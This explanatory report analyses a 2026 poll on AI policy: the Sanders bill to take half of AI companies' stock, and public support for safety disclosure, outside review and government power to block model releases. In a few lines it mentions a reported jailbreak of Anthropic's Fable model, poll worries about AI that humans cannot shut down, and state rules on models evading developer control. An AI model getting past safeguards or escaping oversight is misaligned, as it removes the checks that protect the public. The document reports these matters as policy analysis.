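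Earlier questions can affect later answers by bringing certain thoughts to mind. In a December 2008 Pew Research Center poll, 88% of people who had just rated President George W. Bush were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. Reading about AI can have a similar effect. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an online experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulating AI. A run of questions about weapons and self-interested companies could plausibly raise support for a measure against those companies.

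The questionnaire also asked how excited respondents were about AI in areas such as medicine and scientific research, and one item asked about the United States falling behind China. Respondents had just considered three milder rules, each with more than 80% support, and a 50% stock transfer may have looked extreme by contrast. On balance, the question order probably increased support, but perhaps only slightly. Verasight could have measured the effect by asking a random half of respondents about the stock transfer first.

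## What would the Sanders bill do, and what are the objections?

The Sanders bill would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales by making them issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half of each company. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on checks and public services. The bill would also force companies to split their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days. Courts might strike down the tax, and the $1,000 checks depend on dividends that many AI companies don't pay.

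### Which companies it covers

The reported $200 million threshold matches the U.S. Senate's bill text, which covers any corporation or partnership whose gross receipts from AI businesses exceed that amount in a year. Gross receipts are the money a business takes in before subtracting costs, so a company can qualify while losing money. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) wrongly describes the test as counting money from all sources. Its headline is also wrong, because the checks would be yearly.

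Four kinds of business count as AI businesses:

- **Data centers** that develop or run AI models at scale, and other sites above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need.
- **Computing equipment** for those data centers, including chips, computers, networking gear and storage.
- **AI services**, which means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. The Treasury would adjust that number every year as training methods improve.
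- **Advanced robotics**, meaning machines that use AI to do commercial or industrial work with some independence from human control.

The bill would tax many companies besides the makers of chatbots. Reason lists Nvidia, Dell, Tesla and Waymo among the companies that would owe the tax, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) names Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. A company that only uses AI, such as a bank with a customer service chatbot, would probably owe nothing.

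Companies under common control count as one, so a firm couldn't stay below the threshold by splitting up. The U.S. Senate bill would also require anyone who bought more than $25 million of AI products in a year to report the purchase to the Internal Revenue Service, according to the summary released with it. The reports are meant to help find companies that should be paying.

### How a company pays a tax in stock

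Each company would create new shares and give them to the Treasury, which would put them in the fund. Existing shareholders would not hand over any of their own shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right policy institute American Action Forum, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. Issuing 50 more would give the government only a third of the new total of 150, so the company would have to issue 100 to give it half.

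Suppose the company is worth $1 billion and one investor owns 10 of the original 100 shares:

| | Before the tax | After the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Total shares | 100 | 200 |
| Investor's shares | 10 | 10 |
| Investor's part of the company | 10% | 5% |
| Value of each share | $10 million | $5 million |
| Value of the investor's shares | $100 million | $50 million |
| Fund's part of the company | 0% | 50% |

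The investor keeps all 10 shares but loses half their value, as if the government had taken five of them. Companies normally sell new shares, and the money they receive makes the company more valuable, but here the company would receive nothing. The table assumes that the company's total value stays at $1 billion, which critics of the bill doubt.

The new shares would match the existing ones class by class, which matters because the founders of some technology companies have shares with extra votes. If the 10 shares in the example belonged to a founder and had ten votes each, while the other 90 had one, the founder would start with 100 of 190 votes, a majority. After the tax, the fund would have 190 of 380 votes and the founder 26%. Company rules that limit new shares, or require shareholders to approve them, would not apply.

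Companies would owe the fund more stock even after the initial tax, which Sanders calls a one-time tax. Whenever a company issued new stock, including to employees, it would have to issue an equal amount to the fund. This would keep the government's share from falling below half, so the other owners would bear all of the dilution. If new investors bought 10% of the company, the original owners would drop from 50% to 40%. Without the matching rule, they and the fund would each drop to 45%. AI companies raise a great deal of money by selling stock, so their owners could care about this rule almost as much as the original tax.

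A company that paid too little would owe tax at 60% instead of 50%. Failing to file a return would cost another $1 million, a trivial sum for companies of this size.

### The split between AI and everything else

A company with both AI and other businesses would have to separate them, and only the AI company would owe the tax. For example, Amazon's existing shareholders would keep all of its stores but only half of its AI business. Afterward, the AI company could not run, finance or own part of any other kind of business. It also could not share directors or officers with one, or form joint ventures.

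The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would have to make companies finish the split within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Large companies usually take a year or more to split voluntarily. If a company missed the deadline, the tax would apply anyway.

Axios questions whether anyone could separate AI business from non-AI business, and compares the task to separating online from offline business in 1998. Google's search engine, for example, existed long before chatbots, but it now answers many questions with an AI model, and its advertising revenue pays for much of the company's AI work.

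Read literally, the bill could also stop pension funds and banks from owning stock in AI companies, because it forbids an AI company from being "held by any entity engaged in any business" other than AI. Sanders presumably doesn't intend to bar them, but regulators would have to decide what "held" means.

### Who would vote the shares

The new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and cast all its votes. The president would appoint the seven members and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to a representative of labor, one to a representative of public safety or national security, and three to people with experience in AI, privacy or managing large funds. The other two members would be the chair and vice chair.

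Members would serve for five years, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own stock in AI companies, have worked for one in the previous two years, or take a job with one for five years afterward.

The bill's appointment process is less balanced than Sanders implies when he writes in his summary that the president would choose from "a list of bipartisan names provided by Congress." The Senate majority leader would write the lists for four seats and the speaker of the House for three. They would have to consult senior members of the other party on five of the seats, but not on the chair or vice chair. If one party controlled both chambers, as Republicans did when Sanders introduced the bill, its leaders would write every list.

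The commission would also put as many representatives on each company's board as its shares allowed. Sanders told the Senate that the government would have equal representation on each board, according to the Congressional Record. With half of the votes, the fund could block any measure that needs a majority, but it couldn't pass one that every other shareholder opposed. However, many small shareholders never vote, so the fund would often have a majority of the votes cast.

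Directors normally have a legal duty to serve the company and its shareholders. The fund's representatives would instead have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could do this even when it cost the shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes at least every three months.

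### Where the $7 trillion comes from

Sanders' estimate of $7 trillion implies that the businesses subject to the tax are worth $14 trillion. Neither his announcement nor the bill's summary lists the companies included in that figure, but a rough check suggests it is plausible.

Nvidia alone was worth about $5 trillion, according to *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. Investors had valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion, and the British magazine Prospect reported that OpenAI could be worth at least as much once it sold shares to the public. Those three companies would account for about $7 trillion of the $14 trillion. The rest would have to come from the AI businesses of companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which are each worth at least $1 trillion including their other businesses.

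Those businesses are much harder to value, because nobody trades shares in Microsoft's AI business separately from the rest of Microsoft. Where there is no market price, the bill requires the Treasury to use a recent transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method. The $7 trillion is an estimate of what the fund's shares might be worth, and much of it depends on splits that haven't happened.

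The estimate also uses prices from before the tax. Phillip Magness, an economist at the Independent Institute, told The Center Square, a news service, that the tax would lower the valuations Sanders uses. Reason magazine makes the same objection. Investors would pay less for shares in a company whose directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

AI stock prices could also fall for reasons unrelated to the bill. The left-leaning economist Dean Baker, in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders’s AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, argues that they are probably in a huge bubble. At its peak, Nvidia was worth about 20% of US economic output, whereas Microsoft never reached 6% during the late-1990s tech bubble. Baker fears that a fund would end up sending public money to billionaires. That could happen if the government bought the shares, but under this bill it would get them for free.

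Sanders gives the same answer to worries about a crash. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he told reporters, as quoted by Munis. He is right that taxpayers would not lose money spent on buying the shares. But the annual payments would shrink along with the fund, which would hurt people or programs that relied on them.

### Could the fund pay everyone $1,000?

The arithmetic behind the $1,000 checks is correct. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,029 each for about 340 million people. The Center Square calculated $1,045 using a slightly smaller population. If the fund's value fell by 30%, to $4.9 trillion, the same calculation would give about $720.

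The bill doesn't guarantee anyone $1,000. It would let Congress spend up to 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus its running costs, but Congress would have to pass a law to do so. The money could go to direct payments, health care, education, housing or the environment. Paying everyone $1,000 would use almost all of the first year's money.

The harder problem is how to get $350 billion in cash. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies are unprofitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would own only half the stock, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, or 5% of their combined value, for it to collect that much. Large American companies typically pay closer to 1%. At that rate the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $206 per person.

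The commission could press companies to pay out more, but that would leave them less money for research and data centers. Schena describes AI companies as "high-growth and cash-hungry" and lists the source of a fund's income among the questions the government would have to answer first.

The fund might also be able to sell shares. Under the bill, no payment shall "require" a sale, which may leave the commission free to choose one, though Roll Call and Axios both reported that the fund could not sell. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who proposed the tax, expect the fund to sell shares regularly and suggest that the government could also borrow against them.

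They argue that a fund this large could sell shares without losing influence. That might be true for small sales, but the fund would start with exactly half of each company, so any sale would take it below half. If it sold 5% of its shares every year to make the payments, its stake would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, and Sanders would have to choose between making the payments and keeping control.

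In an interview for NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026), Sanders called public representation on company boards "the more important point."

### What the survey question left out

As well as the sales threshold, the yearly checks and the public's say in how the companies are run, Verasight's question left out:

- the fact that makers of chips, data centers and robots would owe the tax too
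- the use of new shares, which would halve the stake of every existing owner
- the matching shares for the fund whenever a company issued more stock
- the split between AI and other businesses within 90 days
- the commission's freedom to put other goals ahead of profit
- the ban on using the fund for bailouts

The poll described the transfer fairly, since issuing new shares has the same effect on owners as taking half of their existing ones. But it did not mention that the bill would also break up companies such as Amazon and Google, so the 69% support for the transfer cannot count as support for the breakups.

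### The argument from collective knowledge

Sanders argues that the public deserves half of the AI companies because it supplied what made them valuable. In his Senate speech he listed books, songs, scientific research, computer code, tweets and Reddit comments, all of which AI companies used to train their models, mostly without permission or payment. He quoted Sam Altman's description of training data as humanity's collective experience and knowledge. Sanders said that Norway used its oil to benefit the whole country, and that human knowledge is a far more valuable public resource.

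*Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, replies that this reasoning would justify taking almost anything, since houses, phones and refrigerators also depend on knowledge that other people built up over centuries. It also argues that if companies broke the law by copying creative work, the writers and artists can sue for damages, and that giving stock to the government would not compensate them.

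Bearer-Friend and Polcz see public ownership as a form of compensation. They say AI differs from refrigerators because AI companies copied the material itself on a vast scale, often without consent, and their models would be worthless without it. This is a reasonable answer for the companies that train models, but it doesn't explain why the share should be 50% rather than 10% or 80%.

The argument is much weaker for some of the other companies that would owe the tax. Nvidia might supply more than a third of the $7 trillion, but it designs chips, and that work didn't draw on people's novels and Reddit comments the way training ChatGPT did. A supporter could answer that Nvidia's recent growth depends on demand for models that did use public work, though that link is indirect. The training data also came from all over the world, while only people in the United States would receive the checks.

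### Is it constitutional?

The strongest legal objection is based on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without "just compensation." The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, writing before Sanders released the bill's text, argues that taking half of a company's stock plainly counts as a taking, even if Congress calls it a tax. Otherwise, it argues, the government could seize part of a house and call that a tax payable in land. The blog cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a building owner give up a small part of a roof for cable equipment.

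If courts agreed, the government would have to pay the owners what they lost. That could cost around $7 trillion and would defeat the purpose of the bill.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that taxes don't have to be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in the Chesapeake Bay. The Court treated the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and the professors argue that corporate stock fits the same description.

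The oyster case helps Sanders on the form of payment, but it doesn't settle the rest. Shells carry no votes, so collecting them gave Maryland no control of anyone's business. The Volokh Conspiracy emphasizes control because deciding how to use property is a central part of owning it, and Sanders has openly made control a goal. However, the final bill has the company issue new shares and leaves existing ones with their owners. A court might see that as closer to a tax on the company than a seizure from its shareholders, or it might look only at the result.

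The bill could also conflict with another clause of the Constitution, which requires "direct taxes" to raise money from each state in proportion to its population. A tax on AI stock could hardly meet that requirement, because so much of the industry is in California. The rule doesn't apply to excise taxes, which are taxes on an activity or transaction, so the bill is framed as an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity."

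The label may not keep the Supreme Court from treating the tax as direct. Lawyers have debated for years whether a wealth tax would count as direct, and Brooks and Gamage, in *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax*, think it is uncertain how the Court would decide. They write about wealth taxes in general, but a tax that companies pay in ownership is similar enough to raise the same doubt. Congress would be taking a large legal risk with this bill, and litigation would probably delay any checks for years.

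### Would investors and companies leave?

Magness warns that AI companies could move abroad to escape the tax, or stay and fall behind foreign competitors. The bill tries to prevent moves abroad. If a foreign company bought an American AI company, US tax law would treat the new company as American if the old shareholders owned more than half of it, or if managers still ran it mainly from the United States and at least 25% of its staff, pay, assets or income remained there. Companies with substantial business in their new home country would be exempt from this rule.

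These rules would make it hard for OpenAI or Nvidia to reincorporate abroad while staying in California. They would do much less about people who started their next company in London or Singapore. The bill's definition of an AI company doesn't mention nationality, but the US government would struggle to make a foreign company issue shares to it.

The effect on investment in new American companies could be larger. A company with $199 million in annual AI sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half of its stock. Startup investors would know that success would halve the value of their stake. Some promising companies might hold down their sales for a while or raise less money.

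Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that a tax written into law would at least be predictable. They contrast it with the government's sudden order in June that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, which they present as a warning of what happens when companies depend on deals with officials. Investors value predictability, but losing half the company would still be a large loss. Neither the professors nor Magness estimates how much investment would fall.

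Ordinary savers with retirement accounts or public pensions could lose money too, as Axios points out. A person with $20,000 of affected shares in a retirement account would lose about $10,000, or roughly ten years of $1,000 checks. Someone with no shares would receive the checks without losing anything. Since wealthy people own most stock, the bill would still redistribute money toward poorer Americans overall, as Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue.

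### Political control and conflicts of interest

Critics on the left and right fear that a president could use the fund to control the AI companies. Baker asks why any progressive would want to give Donald Trump more power over private business. The Volokh Conspiracy asks Sanders' supporters a similar question and advises against creating powers they would not trust their opponents with. American Action Forum adds that companies might start choosing suppliers for their connections to the White House, and that independent directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation.

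Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the commission is modeled on the Federal Reserve, the central bank, which Congress designed to resist political pressure. A president could remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." But that protection may be weak, since Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 although its founding law contains the same wording. The president would also choose every member, even if congressional leaders wrote the lists.

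Baker suggests that companies pay in non-voting shares, which would give the government income but no control. That would remove most of this objection, but it would also remove what Sanders considers the main benefit.

Critics also worry that ownership would make the government a worse regulator. According to Schneier on Security, if the public's income depended on AI stocks, officials would have a reason to weaken safety rules, limit competition and encourage people to use AI where it isn't suitable. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and could not do so neutrally as a part-owner (reported by Leddy in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). In the Washington Examiner article *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that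 the government would have an incentive to make sure these companies never failed.

The bill's ban on bailouts only partly answers Kimball's objection. It stops the commission from using the fund's money to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still use other money. Pressure for such a rescue would grow as more households came to expect a check.

The bill's effect on the conflict of interest is mixed. The fund would gain from higher profits, but the commission's first duties would be to workers, public safety, competition and the environment, and its members could accept lower profits to serve them. Reason calls this self-defeating because lower profits would shrink the fund that is supposed to benefit everyone. The trade-off is real, but it doesn't contradict Sanders's aims, because he ranks control above the payments. Members of Congress who had promised their voters checks might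 put the payments first.

The same commission would also own a 50% stake in companies that compete with one another. Competition law forbids one person to serve as a director of two rivals, because that person could use the position to reduce competition. The fund could appoint different people to each board, but they would all work toward the same goals. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' behavior, but the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this ban.

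### David Sacks and the "stupidity tax"

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote on X on June 5 that he could "almost support" the proposal as a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). He aimed the insult mostly at AI executives. He blamed the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic for public anger at their companies, saying they had frightened people with predictions of massive job losses and failed to explain AI's benefits.

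Sacks did not endorse the plan. Two weeks before the bill's text came out, he warned that the plan would speed up a merger of corporate and government power, and that officials could use AI to watch Americans, rewrite history and punish people with the wrong opinions.

The bill gives the commission no direct access to AI models, and its five goals don't include policing speech. But "public safety" is a broad term, and directors can influence almost anything a company does. Sanders responds that a handful of billionaires already have this kind of power and voters cannot remove them. That is a fair point about the present, but it does not show that a president's appointees would use the power better.

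### Progress in Congress

The bill has made almost no progress. Sanders introduced it on June 18, and the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee the same day, according to the U.S. Senate record. By mid-August he was still its only sponsor, and the committee had taken no action. The bill had not become law by December 2026, and there is no sign that the committee ever held a hearing or a vote on it. If both chambers do not pass it before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

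Sanders told NPR that he sees a way for such a bill to pass, but that voters would first have to elect candidates who support it. He compared the bill to his proposal for a pause on building data centers. He said that proposal had little support at first, but two state legislatures had since passed versions of it.

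## What did respondents say about safety disclosure and government control of AI?

About nine in ten respondents supported making AI companies publish their safety-test results and submit their most powerful systems to outside review, and 81% would let the federal government block a risky release. Republicans supported all three rules almost as often as Democrats. But the questions didn't mention costs or offer a "not sure" answer, and support for government control was much lower on a similar question that did offer that answer. As of early December 2026, no federal law imposed any of the three rules, though California required some disclosure.

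### The three rules

Verasight listed the rules together and asked all 1,690 respondents whether they strongly supported, supported, opposed or strongly opposed each one.

The first of the three would make companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Such tests check, for example, whether a model will help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. This is probably the least demanding proposal, since the leading developers already publish many of their results when they release a model. As worded, the rule doesn't tell a company what to test, so a company could run few tests and publish only those results. It also wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a model that did badly.

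The second rule, which also drew 89% support, would require independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment. A company would have to give outsiders access to an unreleased model and wait for them to finish, which could put it at a disadvantage when competitors are weeks apart. Respondents were not told who would choose or pay the evaluators, or whether a bad review would prevent the release.

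The third proposal would let the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk." It is the only one of the three that could clearly keep a product off the market, and its support was lower, at 81%. The condition is loose because every powerful model poses some risk, and the question doesn't specify how serious the risk must be, who decides, or whether the company can appeal. Supporters may have had different risks in mind, such as a model that helps terrorists make a virus or a chatbot that gives bad medical advice.

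Much of this support was strong. In its July summary, Verasight puts strong support at 55% for disclosure, 53% for outside review and 45% for the power to block. (The summary gives total support for the last as 80%, probably because of rounding.)

Democrats and Republicans barely differed on these measures. Verasight reports that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans supported disclosure, 91% and 87% supported outside review, and 83% and 80% supported the power to block. On the stock transfer, the parties were 23 points apart even when the question didn't name Sanders.

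Age made more difference, mainly to how strongly people felt:

| Age | Strongly support disclosure | Strongly support outside review | Strongly support power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 47% | 45% | 41% |
| 30–49 | 52% | 51% | 40% |
| 50–64 | 57% | 54% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 63% | 60% | 52% |

If the youngest and oldest groups each had about 340 people, the 16-point gap between them on disclosure has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Total support for disclosure rose from 83% among people under 30 to 96% among those 65 and over. Support for the stock transfer showed the opposite pattern and was highest among the youngest adults.

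### The concerns behind the answers

The age pattern makes more sense next to the survey's questions about specific dangers, which worried older people more.

| Concern | Very concerned | Somewhat | Not at all | Very concerned, under 30 | Very concerned, 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other critical infrastructure | 51% | 39% | 10% | 42% | 61% |
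| Help with biological or chemical weapons | 48% | 39% | 13% | 34% | 59% |
| AI that humans can't control or shut down | 46% | 39% | 15% | 34% | 56% |
| AI speeding up the development of more powerful AI | 43% | 43% | 14% | 29% | 53% |
| The US falling behind China in AI | 25% | 40% | 35% | 16% | 29% |

About as many respondents were worried about job losses as about weapons. Verasight offered only three answers, so someone slightly concerned had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all." This makes the "very concerned" column more informative. Verasight did not ask in these questions how likely people thought the dangers were.

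In June, only a quarter of respondents were very concerned about falling behind China, and about half of those under 30 were not concerned at all. This limited the appeal of a common argument against AI regulation, that rules would let Chinese companies catch up.

The list of dangers comes after the three rules on Verasight's results page, so it probably didn't raise the 89% figure. The earlier questions about anxiety might have. A third of respondents reported a great deal of anxiety over privacy and over whether information and media are authentic.

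Hostility to AI companies doesn't explain the demand for rules, because most people who wanted the companies to disclose their test results didn't think those companies did more harm than good. When respondents rated industries, 37% thought AI companies did more harm than good, compared with 51% for social media companies and 75% for tobacco companies. Even if all of that 37% supported disclosure, they would be less than half of the 89% who did.

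### Who should decide what is safe

Forty-three percent of respondents thought the rules AI companies suggest for themselves were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were designed mainly to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and the remaining third weren't sure. The youngest adults were the most suspicious: 53% thought the rules mainly served the companies, compared with 39% of people aged 50 and over.

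The wording makes these numbers a little hard to interpret. The suspicious answer was that companies were favoring established players and blocking competition, so respondents who thought companies merely wanted good publicity had no answer that exactly fit their view. The question also didn't name a particular proposal. Few respondents can have read one, so their answers probably reflect a general impression of the industry.

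Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. Forty-nine percent chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) again answered similarly in choosing the government.

The 49% support for giving the government the final say is hard to reconcile with the 81% support for letting it block a release, because a power to block is a kind of final say. At least 32% of respondents must have supported the power to block without giving the government the final say in general. Some may have wanted the government to act only against proven risks. The "final say" question also included a reason to side with companies, that they "understand the technology better than regulators."

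The "not sure" option probably explains more of the gap. Among people who chose a side, 77% chose the government, which is close to 81%. This fits the earlier research on questions without a "don't know" option, where unsure people who had to choose divided much like everyone else. The two questions differ in several ways, so this isn't a controlled test, but it suggests that a good part of the 81% came from people with no firm view.

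### The dispute over Anthropic's models

Verasight asked respondents whom they trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe. Thirty percent chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% had no opinion. The published question doesn't identify the model, so respondents presumably read an introduction that Verasight left out of its results.

The dispute was almost certainly the one that followed a government order of June 12, six days before the survey began. Verasight's announcement describes it as a battle over a new model's safety. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But that dispute was about how the military could use Anthropic's models, not whether a new one was safe.

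The June 12 order covered Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public that week, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards and tightly limited access. It was an export control, a rule that restricts what Americans may supply to foreigners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. An Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to advanced AI.

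According to Anthropic, the government's letter did not specify its concern, but officials seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak," a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known flaws of a kind that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but outside critics also objected to how the government acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it followed a single report, apparently from Amazon, and no formal testing.

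Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations helped it spend thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards before launch. The US government still pulled the model within days. Outside review, which 89% of respondents supported, would not by itself settle who is right when evaluators and officials disagree.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, the day after Verasight released its results. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, reported that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, work with the government on procedures for future ones, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

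Respondents therefore answered while Fable was offline and the facts were in dispute, so having no opinion was sensible. The text of Verasight's announcement gives the 30% and the 14% but not the 56%. Verasight also argues that support for regulation reflects trust in the government. That conclusion is too strong, because the poll asked people whom they trusted more "if you had to pick," and a person who distrusted both could still have chosen the government. Party loyalty may also have affected the answers, since the government was the Trump administration. Republicans preferred it to Anthropic by 38% to 9%. Verasight says that Democrats also trusted the government more, but gives no figures for them.

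Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets up a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. The company therefore agrees with the 81% on the basic power. The disagreement was about procedure, which Verasight's question did not mention. Some opponents of such a power think good procedures wouldn't be enough. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that even a well-meant regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool.

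### Does 89% support mean people would pay for it?

Verasight didn't tell respondents that outside reviews could delay new products or raise their price, or that published safety test results might help hackers. Without hearing such drawbacks, respondents may have found it hard to think of a reason to oppose publishing the tests. Verasight also didn't ask them to rank AI regulation against inflation, health care or any other issue, so the poll doesn't show whether people who strongly support disclosure consider it when they vote.

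In other polls, a majority still supported safety rules when the question mentioned a drawback. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred faster development, even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, presented most of the policies in its June poll alongside the strongest objection to each. Likely voters still chose mandatory standards over every alternative.

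These results make it unlikely that the 89% would fall sharply once people heard a counter-argument. But slower development is an easy trade-off to accept. Fifty-three percent of Verasight's respondents disagreed that they were excited about what AI could bring to their lives, and many of them might not mind a delay. A question about paying more each month for a chatbot, or waiting longer for a new medical tool, would be a harder test.

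### The Annenberg trend

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a different question, twice, and its results show less agreement. Respondents said whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The shares who answered "too little" come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

| | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 |
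|---|---|---|
| All adults | 65% | 68% |
| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Independents | 61% | 61% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |

Only 8% answered "too much" in each survey. The overall rise was 2.5 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to +7.2, so opinion may not have changed at all. Among the 1,241 people who took part both times, answers moved 3.4 points toward "too little," but that interval also included zero, if barely. Over the same months, opposition to new data centers near respondents' homes rose from 49% to 61%, so the surveys could detect a large shift. The second survey began on June 16, four days after the order against Anthropic, and neither the order nor its publicity seems to have changed opinion on regulation much.

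Annenberg's panel is a random sample, and its second survey overlapped with Verasight's. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 points in Annenberg's survey but only 2 points on Verasight's disclosure question. These results are compatible, because a Republican can want companies to publish safety tests and still think that the government, under a Republican president, has done about enough. Verasight's respondents were nearly unanimous about particular rules in the abstract, but party matters more when people judge the government's record.

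AI regulation still divides the parties less than most issues do. In the spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to say she would have done better on AI regulation, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. That was the smallest gap of any issue tested. On immigration, inflation and the economy it was 75 or 76 points. (This release also puts "too little" at 72% among independents in the spring. The later report counts people who gave no party as independents, which may be why its figure is 61%.)

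The Annenberg results also suggest that Verasight's age pattern does not mean young adults want less regulation. In the summer survey, 74% of people under 30 said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of those 65 and over. That difference could easily be chance, since the youngest group had only 213 people, but the survey shows no sign of a gap in the other direction.

### What the law required by December 2026

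Congress had passed no law requiring AI companies to publish safety tests, submit to outside review or get approval before releasing a model. The main federal policy was an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

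Even if every company took part, the government would see the models under confidentiality rules and the public would learn little, so this would not be the disclosure that respondents supported. The framework also would not cover every powerful model. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still secret on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner, who wrote both articles, works for the center, a left-leaning think tank that is highly critical of Trump.

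The think tank argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the government forced Fable offline, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, then waited until July for permission to release it widely. OpenAI had no clear legal duty to wait, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor. "Licensing" seems a fair description of how the system worked that summer. The government was in effect using the power that 81% of respondents supported, but without a law or published standards telling companies what to expect.

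Outside review also remained largely voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of others urged the Senate to make independent audits mandatory, arguing that companies decide how far their voluntary commitments go. The White House has since set a December 31 deadline for developers of the most advanced models to hire outside safety auditors. No law backs that deadline, so it may depend on the same kind of informal pressure that worked on OpenAI.

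Some states had gone further on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and its strictest rules apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. With each new model, these companies must publish a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and what they found. As the law defines them, those risks include help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control, which are similar to the dangers Verasight listed. Companies may withhold details to protect trade secrets or security. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators but don't have to use any, and the law doesn't let California block a release. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

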